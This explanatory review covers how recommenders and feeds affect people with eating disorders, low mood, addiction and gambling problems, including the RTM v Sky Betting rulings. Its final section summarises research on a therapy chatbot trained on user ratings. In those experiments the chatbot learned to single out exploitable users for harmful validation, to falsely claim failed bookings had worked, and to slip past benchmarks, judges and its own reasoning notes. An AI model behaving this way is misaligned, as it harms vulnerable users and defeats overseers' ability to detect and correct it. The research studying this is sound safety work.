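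### Experiments with videos, and studies over months

Blackburn and Hogg (2024), in *#ForYou?*, ran an experiment with 273 women aged 18 to 28. They randomly assigned 126 of them to watch a compilation of TikTok videos in which young women restricted food, joked about starving themselves and gave tips such as eating ice cubes to curb hunger. About a minute of the compilation was ordinary "fitspiration", meaning workouts and juice cleanses that promised a smaller waist. The other 147 women watched videos of nature, cooking, animals and comedy. Both compilations lasted seven to eight minutes.

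Before and after, the women rated how they felt about their bodies at that moment, on a scale from 1 to 9 where higher is better. They also completed a questionnaire, scored from 22 to 110, on how far they had adopted society's ideals of appearance and how much pressure they felt to meet them.

| Average score | Body image before | Body image after | Appearance ideals before | Appearance ideals after |
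|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-anorexia videos | 4.10 | 3.66 | 68.91 | 70.79 |
| Neutral videos | 4.39 | 4.22 | 67.18 | 66.80 |

Body image fell by 0.44 points in the first group and by 0.17 in the second, which watched neutral videos. The 0.27-point difference is statistically significant but small, about a sixth of a standard deviation. The women in the second group may have felt worse because answering the same questions twice drew attention to their bodies, or because two minutes of the neutral footage also showed arms, legs and hands.

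The random assignment makes this good evidence that such videos can worsen body image within minutes, but it is weak evidence about illness. The women were not patients, and Blackburn and Hogg removed the one participant who disclosed a past eating disorder. They also did not measure how long the effect lasted. The exposure was unrealistic, since almost every minute of the compilation was harmful, compared with about one video in 100 in the average patient's feed.

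Another 555 women started the study but gave incomplete responses. Most of them left during questionnaires on body image and eating that came before the videos, so the dropouts probably didn't distort the comparison between the groups much. But the timing suggests that the women most troubled by these subjects are missing, in which case the effect on vulnerable users could be larger than the one measured. Blackburn and Hogg cite research by Green in which people with diagnosed eating disorders reported worse symptoms after ten minutes of pro-anorexia content on Tumblr, a blogging site.

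Newton (2024), in *TikTok use could lead to higher risk of eating disorders, study suggests*, reported that TikTok responded by pointing to its rules, which forbid "showing or promoting disordered eating and dangerous weight loss behaviours". Yet 64% of the women in the experiment said they had seen disordered-eating content on their own For You pages. Milder content may have weaker effects. In a study that Blackburn and Hogg discuss, Pryde and Prichard showed young women fitspiration videos without the more harmful themes. The women's mood worsened and they compared themselves with others more, but they did not become more dissatisfied with their bodies.

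Few studies follow people for longer, and their results are inconclusive. In one reviewed by Griffiths and colleagues, Maes and Vandenbosch surveyed 229 Belgian adolescent girls three times over about nine months. They found no significant effect of TikTok use on later body image, or of body image on later use, but they had too few participants to detect changes within individuals. Strickland and colleagues followed 252 female students for nine weeks. Those who began with more disordered eating later engaged more with videos about restrictive eating, and both increased over time. That fits a feedback loop, but the analysis did not separate changes within each student from lasting differences between students.

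Time spent on TikTok predicts little in these studies. In Blackburn and Hogg's sample, women who used it for more than three hours a day scored somewhat higher for disordered eating than those who used it for an hour or less (19.1 against 14.8), but differences across the four levels of use were not significant. Dondzilo, Rodgers and Dietel (2024), in *Association between engagement with appearance and eating related TikTok content*, surveyed 230 students and also found no link between screen time and symptoms. Students who engaged more with content about looks and eating did have more symptoms, and this link was statistically mediated by what TikTok then recommended to them and how often they compared themselves with others. Daily time limits, a common safeguard in apps, would therefore miss much of what seems to matter.

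### Low mood and negative browsing

Eating disorders are an unusual case because so much online content is about food and bodies. Kelly and Sharot looked more broadly at negative text on any subject. In their experiment, described earlier, reading negative pages lowered people's mood and led them to choose more negative pages afterwards. To look for the same pattern in everyday life, they asked 164 people on each of five days, and another 400 on a single day, to rate their mood just before and just after browsing.

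People in a worse mood went on to read more negative pages, and people who read more negative pages felt worse afterwards, even after accounting for their initial mood. Both links were weak. A one-standard-deviation difference in mood was associated with a difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation in how negative the pages were, and the link from reading to later mood was weaker still. Positive text had no consistent relationship with mood.

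These results held when the researchers excluded everyone who had visited password-protected social-media pages, so the cycle can occur without a personalised feed. A feed could still strengthen the cycle by showing people bleak material they would otherwise have to search for.

The most encouraging finding in this work is that people may choose fewer negative pages when they know how those pages tend to make people feel. Kelly and Sharot showed 109 people pages of search results, each with a negative, a neutral and a positive link on the same topic. About half of them also saw a label beside each link, a small scale indicating whether the page tended to make people feel better or worse. This group chose fewer negative pages, although the result was only just significant (p = 0.043). In a follow-up, all 200 people saw the labels. They chose positive pages 48% of the time and negative ones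 24%, and felt better after the more positive pages. The follow-up had no group without labels, so it can't show that the labels themselves improved anyone's mood.

This suggests that many people read upsetting material without wanting to be upset. Such material can still be worth reading. Kelly and Sharot note that an unpleasant page could save the life of someone looking up whether smoking causes cancer, and they recommend also labelling how useful and informative a page is. They did not test the labels on depressed people, whom a "feel worse" label might deter less.

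### Meta's own research and test accounts

Social-media companies hold all their users' records, so they can study exposure on a scale that outside researchers can't. Meta, which owns Instagram, surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–2024 school year on whether they felt bad about their bodies after using the app. Its researchers then sampled posts that the same teenagers had seen over three months. Reuters made the internal study public in *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025).

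Duan (段) gives the main figures in a Chinese-language summary of that story for the news site cnyes. Among the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, "eating disorder adjacent" posts made up 10.5% of what they saw, compared with 3.3% for the others. Posts that Meta classed as adult themes, risky behaviour, or violence and suffering made up 27% of what the same 223 saw, almost twice the share for other teenagers.

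Meta's category is much broader than the pro-eating-disorder videos in the TikTok research. It includes posts on disordered eating, explicit judgements about body types, and "prominent display" of the chest, buttocks or thighs, so a swimwear advertisement might count. The 10.5% is therefore not comparable with the 1.2% average share of pro-eating-disorder videos in the TikTok patients' feeds. The ratio between Meta's two groups is more informative. It is in the same direction as the TikTok results and comes from a sample more than 12 times as large.

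Meta's study has the same weakness. Its researchers stressed that they had found a correlation and that some teenagers may have looked for these posts. Instagram also shows users posts from accounts they have chosen to follow. But the researchers noted that Meta's own advisers had recommended limiting posts of this kind, although Instagram's rules allowed them. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the study showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and that Meta was working to bring what teenagers see into line with PG-13 film standards.

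According to a press report in the record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2021), internal researchers warned in March 2020 that Instagram's Explore page of recommended posts could send users deep into harmful content.

Test accounts can partly avoid the problem that real users' feeds reflect their earlier choices. A new account has no history, so its recommendations cannot be a response to years of symptoms. For *Scary Feeds*, the campaign group Accountable Tech worked with five young people who each tested a new Instagram Teen Account for two weeks in spring 2025. These accounts restrict sensitive content by default, but Instagram still recommended sexual content to all five testers, and content about body image and disordered eating to four.

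Five accounts are enough to show that the restrictions can fail, but not how often. If they were a random sample, the true share receiving body-image content could be anywhere from about 28% to more than 99%. The design also had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that Instagram recommends more of this content to vulnerable teenagers than to anyone else. A broader report by Arturo Bejar, a former Meta employee, and four non-profit groups called Instagram's protections for teenagers "woefully ineffective", according to AP News' *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises* (2025).

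An earlier investigation by Reset and the Tech Transparency Project addressed vulnerability more directly. The Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* describes how Instagram recommended accounts full of images of underweight women to users who showed an interest in getting thin. Some of these accounts listed goal weights as low as 77 pounds (35 kg). This is direct evidence that the software could respond to a sign of vulnerability by recommending dangerous content. A stronger audit would run many pairs of accounts that were identical except for one behaviour, such as lingering on dieting videos, and compare the recommendations each received.

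### Support, recovery and why feeds mix them with harm

Many people with mental illness value what they find in feeds. *'Falling down the rabbit hole'* (Parnell, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that online spaces help people with eating disorders to form communities, feel understood and seek help. Parnell and colleagues also interviewed 17 young adults in the UK who had experienced an eating disorder or disordered eating. These participants found it helpful to see people with eating disorders leading full lives outside the illness. *TikTok, Body Image Content, and User Wellbeing*, a survey of TikTok users, found that those who had seen videos promoting acceptance of different bodies felt less pressure to meet social ideals, though people who already felt less pressure may have been more likely to be shown such videos.

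The 42 patients in *Blurring the Boundaries* also received an average of 139 recovery videos in the month, between three and four times the number of pro-eating-disorder videos. Even the harmful communities may have less effect than they seem to. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024), a study of eating-disorder discussions on several platforms, reports no evidence that joining pro-anorexia conversations causes an eating disorder or worsens an existing one. It still describes these communities as harmful, because they make the illness seem normal and may delay recovery.

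Patients who received more recovery videos also received more pro-eating-disorder videos, with a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean that the two rankings of patients matched exactly. The correlation was still 0.81 after Griffiths and colleagues adjusted for the total number of videos each patient had received. They detected no link between recovery videos and symptoms, but the sample was again too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

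Some of the overlap between recovery content and harmful content occurs within individual posts. The researchers examined 250 posts with popular recovery hashtags and found that 58% contained genuine recovery themes, such as challenging guilt about eating, 50% contained something that reinforced the disorder, and many contained both. For example, someone may post "before and after" photographs to celebrate regained health, but the "before" photograph may show a severely underweight body to a viewer who envies it. The researchers' judgements were partly subjective. They also searched for the posts without a personal account, so the percentages may differ in people's own feeds.

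Ranking adds a second kind of overlap, which Griffiths and colleagues call "algorithmic linkage". Content-based filtering could treat a recovery video and a pro-anorexia video as similar because they may share hashtags, the word "anorexia", a thin body and a plate of food. Collaborative filtering could link them even when they have nothing visible in common, because both hold the attention of people with eating disorders.

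Suppose 3% of all users watch a calorie-diary video to the end, but 30% of people who finish eating-disorder recovery videos do. The software estimates that anyone who finishes a recovery video is ten times as likely as the average user to finish the diary, and moves it up their feed. The estimate is correct, but it doesn't reflect that some of those viewers were trying to get better and found the diary hard to turn away from.

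Golbeck found a similar pattern on Pinterest, which recommended material that reinforced eating disorders after users viewed posts about recovery. On TikTok, the evidence for such a sequence comes mostly from interviews. Parnell and colleagues' participants described watching one helpful video, then receiving harmful ones and feeling a strong urge to watch them despite knowing they were unhelpful. Kleinberg and colleagues' impulsive self would behave in much the same way. Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* describes separate interviews with 31 UK adults who had current or past eating disorders. Participants who had looked for recovery content described repetitive cycles of weight-loss and beauty videos. Both groups were recalling experiences that had stood out, and neither study checked these recollections against the participants'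 feeds.

Users can try to correct their feeds, but nobody has shown how well this works for people with eating disorders. On TikTok, they can press "Not interested", block creators or reset the feed. One participant in Parnell and colleagues' study had tried the button and felt that the feed "seems to be working against you sometimes". Griffiths and colleagues think that these steps may help, but that withholding likes from harmful videos probably won't, because watch time still affects the feed. They also doubt the common advice to follow recovery accounts, unless users actively remove harmful material as well.

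A health app with a clinician-reviewed library would have fewer conflicting messages that its recommender could fail to tell apart. An app that recommends members' posts, or suggests other members to talk to, would be more like a social-media feed. The members who behave most like a person with anorexia may include both people who are recovering and people who are determined not to recover.

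## What happens when personalisation meets addiction?

A person with an addiction may resolve in the morning to stay sober and badly want a drink by the evening. A recommender collects data at both times, but a log of clicks doesn't show which wish the person would stand by. *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies*, a review from November 2026, describes addiction as a chronic, relapsing disorder in which people have reduced control over a rewarding behaviour and continue it despite harmful consequences. People can become addicted to alcohol and other drugs, and also to gambling, which clinicians recognise as a behavioural addiction.

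### Craving and engagement

According to the review, this persistence comes partly from how dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, guides learning. When something turns out better than expected, dopamine reinforces whatever the person did to get it. This helps explain why activities with unpredictable rewards, such as gambling, are so hard to give up. Long-term drug use also reduces one type of dopamine receptor associated with restraint, which may be why some patients can't stop even though they know they should.

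Cravings vary with places, moods and reminders, so a person's behaviour can change a lot within a day. In an invented example, a man who stopped drinking three months ago has strong cravings on 8 evenings in a month. He opens his recovery app twice on each of those evenings, but only four times on the other 22 days combined. The app can show him either a breathing exercise or a forum thread where members reminisce about drinking.

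| | When calm | During a craving | Whole month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times he opens the app | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Chance he picks the thread if shown it | 10% | 60% | 50% |
| Chance he does the exercise if shown it | 40% | 30% | 32% |

He has cravings on about a quarter of his days, but those days supply 80% of the data. Software that ranks by his average behaviour would always show the thread. A recommender that also used the time of day would show the exercise when he is calm and the thread during cravings. He would be expected to open 11.2 items a month instead of 10, which a developer might count as an improvement, but he would still get the thread whenever he was most at risk.

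Kleinberg and colleagues modelled a similar conflict between a person's impulsive and considered selves. Craving complicates this further because it also affects when the app collects most of its data. Asking the man on a calm day what he wants to see on a bad evening would probably reveal more about his considered wishes than another month of clicks.

Opening a recovery app during a craving may still be one of the best things he could do. The review describes "just-in-time" interventions, which use data from phones and sensors to offer support when someone needs it, as promising. Data that reveal a craving could help the software choose the exercise, if its developers had set it to prevent drinking rather than to maximise how often he opened the app.

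### What recovery apps recommend

Some developers aim to prevent relapse. *Addict Free* (Yang, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) describes an app mainly for people giving up alcohol or tobacco. The app predicts relapse from places and times, then recommends activities to take the user's mind off the addiction. Users can also ask one another for advice and encouragement.

Relapse is a much better target than app opens, but it is harder to record. If an app depends on users to report a relapse, someone who is ashamed of one may stop using the app. The software would then lack data on the cases most important for training it.

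Other recommenders choose which messages to send users. *Design of two combined health recommender systems for tailoring messages* (2016) describes a stop-smoking app from an EU-funded project that sends motivational messages after a user's quit date. The researchers wanted to learn, among other things, which topics motivate each user most. They planned to judge the recommenders by app statistics and a satisfaction questionnaire, neither of which shows whether someone is still smoking. In *Tailoring motivational health messages for smoking cessation using an mHealth recommender system*, Hors-Fraile, Schneider and colleagues (2018) planned to link a message recommender to electronic health records, which could supply a diagnosis that a sign-up form misses.

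"Engagement" can also mean something more useful than time in an app. In *A Mobile App to Enhance Behavioral Activation Treatment for Substance Use Disorder*, Paquette, Rubalcava and colleagues (2021) added an app to a brief group treatment to encourage people to practise the treatment's skills more between sessions. Someone could do that while hardly looking at a phone.

Recommending other members is riskier than recommending messages, because developers can review a message before anyone sees it. Collaborative filtering might match two members because both are awake and craving at midnight. They could talk each other through the craving or arrange to buy drugs together. If developers optimise for time in the app, the software would also learn to suggest calls to a counsellor less often, because a call takes the user out of the app.

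Even a well-meant warning can prompt the behaviour it is meant to prevent. *Testing Safer Gambling Video Advertising* (Campbell, Mawby and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of videos that promote safer gambling. Many of the gambling companies' videos increased people's intentions to gamble, while a video about stigma from the British charity GambleAware reduced them. GambleAware commissioned the trial, so it had an interest in its own video succeeding, and people do not always act on their intentions. But the result is a reason to test protective messages before sending them. For example, a notification that says "You are near a bar where you used to drink" might remind someone of the bar at the wrong moment.

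There is very little evidence on whether these recommendations are safe. No published trial appears to have tested whether a recommender in an app for alcohol or drug problems makes relapse more or less likely. The closest research concerns smoking. *A recommender system to quit smoking with mobile motivational messages* (Hors-Fraile, Malwade and colleagues, 2018) sets out a plan for a randomised trial. *A Mobile Health Solution Complementing Psychopharmacology-Supported Smoking Cessation* (Carrasco-Hernandez, Jódar-Sánchez and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of an app with a recommender, used alongside medication. A trial of a whole app can show whether it helps people quit, but not whether the recommender's choices are better or safer than random ones.

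A smoker who relapses can try again the next week, but someone who returns to opioids after months without them may die from a dose they once tolerated. Evidence from stop-smoking apps therefore offers little reassurance about apps for people with opioid addiction. The review of AI tools for behavioural addictions lists limited validation among the field's main challenges.

### How Sky Betting profiled a man with a gambling problem

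Much more is known about personalisation by gambling companies, partly because of a court case. The claimant, known only as RTM, had a gambling problem that he overcame by early 2019. He sued the companies behind Sky Betting and Gaming over how they had used his data and marketed to him in the two years before then. SBC News' *Sky Betting and Gaming data consent case to return to High Court* puts his losses at £45,000.

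Computer Weekly's article on the case, *High Court*, reports that the company kept about 500 behavioural data points on each customer and updated them continuously. It also received data from other firms, including 83 data points from one and 19,000 from another. Its marketing team used models to predict customers' behaviour, and customers' responses to marketing became new data, much like the feedback loop described earlier. RTM claimed that he received an average of two marketing emails a day, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025).

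The company's models classed RTM as a "high-value" customer. The company also had a system for suppressing marketing to people at high risk, but it never identified him as one. The trial judge found that the system's financial triggers were too high for a man of his modest means to reach, even when he was spending all the money he could get. For example, a hypothetical trigger of £5,000 a month would never protect someone who earns £1,800 a month and loses all of it.

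Witnesses for the company accepted that some of its most attractive customers might also be those most at risk. A model that ranks customers by spending would be expected to produce this overlap even if nobody intended to exploit addiction, since people who lose control of their gambling usually spend more. When the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator, reprimanded Sky Betting in 2024 over a later use of advertising cookies, it found no evidence that the company had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers.

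Cookies, small files that websites store on a user's device, mattered less in RTM's case than the trial judge had thought. According to Lord Justice Warby's judgment in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026), the company built its profiles mainly from customers' transactions, and there was no evidence that it used cookie data for the emails and offers RTM complained about. Blocking cookies would therefore have done little to protect him. A recovery app can likewise learn a lot about a user's cravings without tracking the user outside the app.

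### The High Court's 2025 ruling on consent

UK law generally requires a person's consent for cookies and marketing emails. The consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. In January 2025, Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled in the High Court that RTM's consent was not good enough. The Court of Appeal has since overturned her decision, so it is not standing law, but her reasoning is worth following because it deals directly with the effect of craving on choice. She considered three things:

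1. *His state of mind.* RTM had clicked "accept and close" and ticked boxes without reading the terms or giving the matter any thought. He had little idea that the company was using his behaviour to target him.
2. *His freedom to choose.* People can validly agree to terms they have chosen not to read. But Collins Rice found that RTM's decisions about gambling were seriously compromised and that he experienced the consent screens as something to get past so that he could gamble.
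3. *The company's evidence.* She thought the consent screens that the company introduced in 2018 were reasonably good evidence of a real choice for most customers. They could not settle the matter for a particular customer when there was evidence to the contrary.

SCL's *High Court rules on targeting advertising to “recovering online gambling addict”* (2025) quotes the judge describing such consent as "too bound up with the craving or compulsion to access gambling". She acknowledged that the decision might be finely balanced and limited it to the facts of RTM's case.

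Collins Rice also accepted that RTM wanted the marketing and perhaps even craved it. That would count as a success under an engagement objective, but she saw the craving as a reason to doubt his consent.

### The Court of Appeal's 2026 decision

On 21 April 2026, the Court of Appeal allowed the company's appeal on all five grounds. According to the court's summary of *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), the test for consent is objective. A company must show that the person did something to signal agreement, such as ticking a box, and that this signal was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It does not have to prove what was in the person's mind, and whether the person was vulnerable is irrelevant to consent.

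Warby gave several reasons, and the other two judges agreed with him. The legislation defines consent as an outward indication of a person's wishes, and earlier European cases had looked at what companies told people and what choices they offered. Under Collins Rice's test, no company could be sure it was complying, because any customer might have an addiction that the company could not detect. Businesses that sell alcohol would face the same problem, as would any company with a customer whom someone else was blackmailing. The law also generally holds people with mental capacity to their decisions, even unwise ones. Finally, RTM had not argued that his addiction made his consent invalid, so the company had not had a fair chance to respond to that reasoning.

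The company and the Information Commissioner had proposed a compromise in which addiction would affect consent if the company knew or should have known about it. Warby rejected this too, partly because courts would have to investigate both the customer's and the company's state of mind.

But he suggested other ways the law might protect people with addictions. If a customer tells a company about a condition that casts real doubt on their ability to choose freely, their agreement might not count as unambiguous. It might also be unfair for a company to use the data of someone it knew, or should have known, was in that position. These remarks were not part of the ruling, but the law firm Lewis Silkin, in *Consent is objective not subjective* (2026), notes that they may have made a different line of argument possible.

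The Court of Appeal set aside the finding that the company was liable and returned the case to the High Court, after inviting submissions on which issues it should decide. RTM's claims that the company used his data unfairly and broke other data-protection principles remain unresolved. The case appears to have had no further ruling by early December 2026.

An objective test can still identify poor practice. According to Swansea University researchers, 86% of UK-licensed gambling websites were breaching data-protection law (*Nine in 10 UK gambling websites breaching data privacy law, study finds*, September 2026).

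In a separate case, the family of Luke Ashton, who died by suicide in April 2021, sued the gambling company Betfair for negligence. They alleged that it had encouraged him to bet and worsened his gambling disorder. Betfair denied the claims, Claims Journal reported in *UK’s Betfair Fighting Landmark Lawsuit on Duty of Care to Gamblers* (2026). In November 2026, the High Court dismissed the case and refused to turn the gambling regulator's code into a duty of care, according to Tupikova's *High Court Dismisses Ashton Negligence Claim Against Betfair* (2026).

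Bethan Lloyd, a partner at Wiggin, said in *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators* (Evans, 2026) that the decision mainly narrows when a company can be held to have known about a customer's disorder. Wiggin is not neutral, since it represented Sky Betting in the RTM appeal. If Lloyd is right, though, a company's ability to detect a disorder may matter less in court than families had hoped.

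### What happened when bettors opted out of marketing

Neither judgment in RTM's case settled how much of his gambling the marketing had caused. That is hard to establish from one man's history, because companies may send more offers to people who already bet heavily. A randomised trial can separate the effect of marketing from the effect of this targeting. Matthew Rockloff of Central Queensland University led one in Australia in July and August 2023, published as *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm* (2026).

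The trial's 227 participants regularly bet on sports and races, and 52% scored in the moderate-risk or problem range on a standard gambling questionnaire. All had agreed in principle to opt out of direct marketing from every betting company they used. The researchers randomly assigned 96 to opt out and provide proof, while the other 131 continued to receive emails, texts and notifications. Over 14 days, participants completed seven surveys, each about the previous 48 hours.

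Compared with those who still received marketing, the people who opted out:

- placed 23% fewer bets
- spent 39% less money
- reported 67% fewer short-term gambling harms

All three differences were statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that direct marketing increases gambling over a couple of weeks, but the size of the effect is uncertain. For harms, the 95% confidence interval runs from about a third of the estimated effect to more than one and a half times it, on the statistical model's scale. Participants reported their own betting and knew which group they were in. Contacting every betting company to opt out might itself have encouraged some participants to cut down, or to report that they had.

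The groups' unequal sizes may be another problem. If some people assigned to opt out left the trial because providing proof was too much trouble, those who remained may have been more determined to gamble less. The trial also compared receiving marketing with opting out of it, not personalised offers with general ones, so it can't show how much of the harm comes from personalisation.

In the University of Bristol's *Study shows bombarding gamblers with offers greatly increases betting and gambling harm*, Rockloff said the results strengthen the case for tighter regulation and potentially a complete ban. A more modest lesson is that people may benefit from being able to stop cues in advance. Participants had to opt out only once, rather than resist each new offer as it arrived.

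### Selling an addictive product and treating an addiction

Gambling companies and recovery apps may use similar software, but their incentives differ. A gambling company makes money from its customers' losses. If it ranks customers by expected revenue, harm can raise a customer's score, because someone who can't stop betting is likely to lose more.

Developers of recovery apps may mistake visits made in distress for signs of recovery. This is a greater danger than any financial incentive to keep users unwell. A subscription business might earn more from a user who struggles for two years than from one who recovers in three months, but it makes no money from a relapse itself, and a user who relapses may cancel.

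The items also differ, because every betting offer encourages people to gamble, while most items in a recovery app are meant to help them abstain or cut down. Evidence that betting offers cause harm therefore does not show that a breathing exercise does. It is more relevant to exceptions such as a forum thread full of drinking stories or a suggested contact who still uses drugs.

Recovery apps also have information that gambling companies often lack. Sky Betting's system had to infer from RTM's behaviour that he was at risk, and it failed to do so. People who join an app to stop drinking have usually told its developers about the problem, so the developers can exclude dangerous items from the start. If a court took up Warby's suggestion about fairness, the developers would also find it harder to argue that they could not have known about the user's problem.

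## Do chatbots trained on user approval single out vulnerable people?

Training a chatbot on a proxy such as users' thumbs-up ratings makes it more likely to write whatever earns approval, much as a recommender shows whatever earns completions. The developers of a recovery app can delete a forum thread full of drinking stories, but they cannot check a chatbot's replies in advance because it writes a new one for each message. While a recommender with 200 exercises can do no worse than show the most harmful one, a chatbot can make up a harmful suggestion that fits one person's circumstances.

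OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. A model first learns from examples of good replies. It then goes through reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method described earlier, with a score for each reply as the reward. The score combines several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The developers choose how much each signal counts.

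Companies have traditionally paid people to judge chatbot replies. Ratings from ordinary users are free and plentiful, and could help tailor a chatbot to each person. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what might happen if a company trained a therapy chatbot on such ratings.

### Training on simulated users

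The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training and rarely gave harmful replies, and instructed it to act as the chatbot in a therapy app. The conversations covered 12 topics, including drinking, drugs, gambling, overspending, theft and violence. Another language model wrote about 77,000 opening situations, each with notes on the user's history and character, followed by a message. In one, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets wants approval for taking medicine from work and selling it.

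No real users took part. A second copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rated the replies from the user's point of view, and the researchers told it what each kind of user wanted. On overspending, for example, "gameable" users wanted the chatbot to support their decision to overspend, and the others wanted it to tell them not to. The gameable users are called exploitable here, because harmful validation could win their approval. Training went in rounds:

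1. The chatbot wrote one reply to each user in a new batch.
2. The rating model scored every reply from 1 to 10.
3. The software gave a thumbs-up to the top sixteenth of the conversations and a thumbs-down to the bottom sixteenth. From 1,600 conversations, that would be 100 of each.
4. Training made replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely.
5. The updated chatbot went back to step 1, and the researchers stopped when ratings no longer rose.

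When every user was exploitable, harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The trained chatbot praised the pharmacist's plan and advised her on how to hide it. The researchers found the same pattern in three models from another family, Gemma-2, the largest more than three times the size of the Llama model.

Few therapy apps would have only exploitable users, since many people would prefer an honest reply to encouragement they know is bad for them. The researchers therefore mixed exploitable users with non-exploitable ones. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to give them harmful replies while treating the other 98% appropriately. According to the researchers' post about the work, also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, exploitable users received almost the same amount of harmful advice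 whatever their share of users.

The researchers illustrate this with Mateo, an invented restaurant owner who has shouted at his staff and his wife and wants to stop. When the character notes described him as willing to explore the causes of his anger, the chatbot trained with 2% exploitable users praised his honesty and offered to help. When the researchers changed only the notes, to say that he believed the chatbot's advice was infallible, the same chatbot blamed his staff and family and told him to assert his dominance. Mateo asked for help with his anger both times, so the change in the notes caused the harmful reply. Training of this kind could therefore also harm trusting people who don't want validation.

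### Why 2% is enough

A chatbot gets the highest average rating by treating the two groups differently. The table shows this with invented ratings.

| What the chatbot does | Rating from exploitable users (2%) | Rating from other users (98%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
| Gives everyone harmful validation | 8 | 3 | 3.10 |
| Validates only exploitable users | 8 | 8 | 8.00 |

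Targeting raises the average score by only 0.08 points. A developer might not notice such a small increase, but training favours any behaviour that raises the score. Williams and colleagues argue in their post that the number of exploitable users in the data matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even if far less than 5% of its training text is about the city. Similarly, a company with millions of users could collect many ratings from a group that makes up 2% of them.

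The chatbot also needs a way to recognise these users. With the ratings in the table, harmful validation gets a higher expected rating only if the person is at least 56% likely to be exploitable. If 2% of all users are exploitable, the chatbot needs a clue that is about 61 times as common among them as among everyone else. The notes in the main experiment gave a very strong clue, describing exploitable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

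The researchers then tried other clues, in tests where half of the users were exploitable:

- *Favourite colour.* The notes hinted that exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the first group even faster than it had with descriptions of gullibility.
- *Clearly different messages.* Without any notes, but with fairly obvious differences between the two groups' opening messages, it also learned faster.
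- *Subtly different messages.* It struggled to tell the groups apart from one message but did better after a second.
- *Identical openings.* Only the user's later replies could reveal which group they belonged to. The chatbot behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and in 20% of those with other users.

The colour test shows that a clue need not be related to vulnerability. This matters for health apps because one that stores no diagnoses might still record that someone writes at 4 am, which could be more common among people in crisis. The test with identical openings shows that poor targeting harms other people too. That test was also easier than finding a group that makes up 2% of users. With equal groups and the same invented ratings, a clue only 1.25 times as common among exploitable users would be enough. Williams and colleagues expect the two rates to change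 with the share of exploitable users.

### Why standard tests missed it

Developers commonly check a model with fixed sets of questions. The researchers used two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and one of toxic language. The first sycophancy test measures how much a user's stated opinion changes the accuracy of the model's quiz answers. The second measures how much the model's comments on a poem, argument or maths solution change when the user claims to like or dislike it. The toxicity score is the share of unfinished sentences that the model completed with toxic text at least once in 25 tries. Higher scores are worse on all three tests.

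| Therapy chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in comments | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on ratings | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| All users exploitable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 2% of users exploitable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Safety examples added to training | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original model. The test questions contained no notes about a gullible user, so they didn't trigger the harmful behaviour. The chatbot in the last row scored best, although the added safety examples had done little to reduce the harmful advice it gave in therapy conversations.

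Reading real conversations would work better, but a developer who read 100 at random would expect only two to involve exploitable users. In the comments on the post, a reader suggested including each user's stored notes in the tests. One of the researchers replied that this would be affordable and would probably detect some, but not all, of the harmful behaviour.

The chatbot's written reasoning did not reliably expose the problem either. When the researchers told it to reason in private notes before replying, it occasionally wrote that it was exploiting a user's weakness, but far more often it argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. In one extreme case, the notes included a statement that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill this user, yet only one of 20 sampled replies advised against taking it. A safety team that searched the reasoning for plans to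 deceive people would have missed most of the harmful replies.

### Why safety examples and automated judges fell short

The researchers first tried mixing standard safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, the chatbot still learned to give harmful advice.

They then had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried several versions, including one with a long list of ethical principles and one that scored harm from 1 to 5. Removing conversations often reduced the harm, but no version reliably prevented it.

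In the therapy conversations, the judge identified most of the harmful replies, and by the end of training it was rejecting almost all of the chatbot's conversations. The chatbot still learned to write harmful replies, which Williams and colleagues attribute to the ratings of the replies that remained. Suppose the judge removes everything with a harm score above 2. If exploitable users prefer replies that score 1.9 to those that score 1.2, training pushes the chatbot towards more validation, and nothing in the remaining data discourages it from going past 2. One chatbot trained in this way agreed with a lorry driver that smoking was necessary for his job, and assured him that it was not there to change his habits.

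The judge failed differently in a second set of conversations, in which the chatbot tried to book tickets and the booking system always returned an error that users could not see. Without a judge, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had worked. Adding the judge led it to talk people out of booking instead, which earned good ratings without a lie that the judge could detect. For instance, it warned someone who wanted to attend a film festival that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring.

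In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiments, Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, because removing one kind of manipulation lets another appear as long as the ratings still reward it. A listener asked whether developers could train a model to identify exploitable users and leave out their ratings. Carroll thought the idea might have merit, since the relevant traits sometimes appeared in the chatbot's reasoning. However, developers would then need a system for detecting vulnerable people, and its mistakes would leave some exploitable users' ratings in the data.

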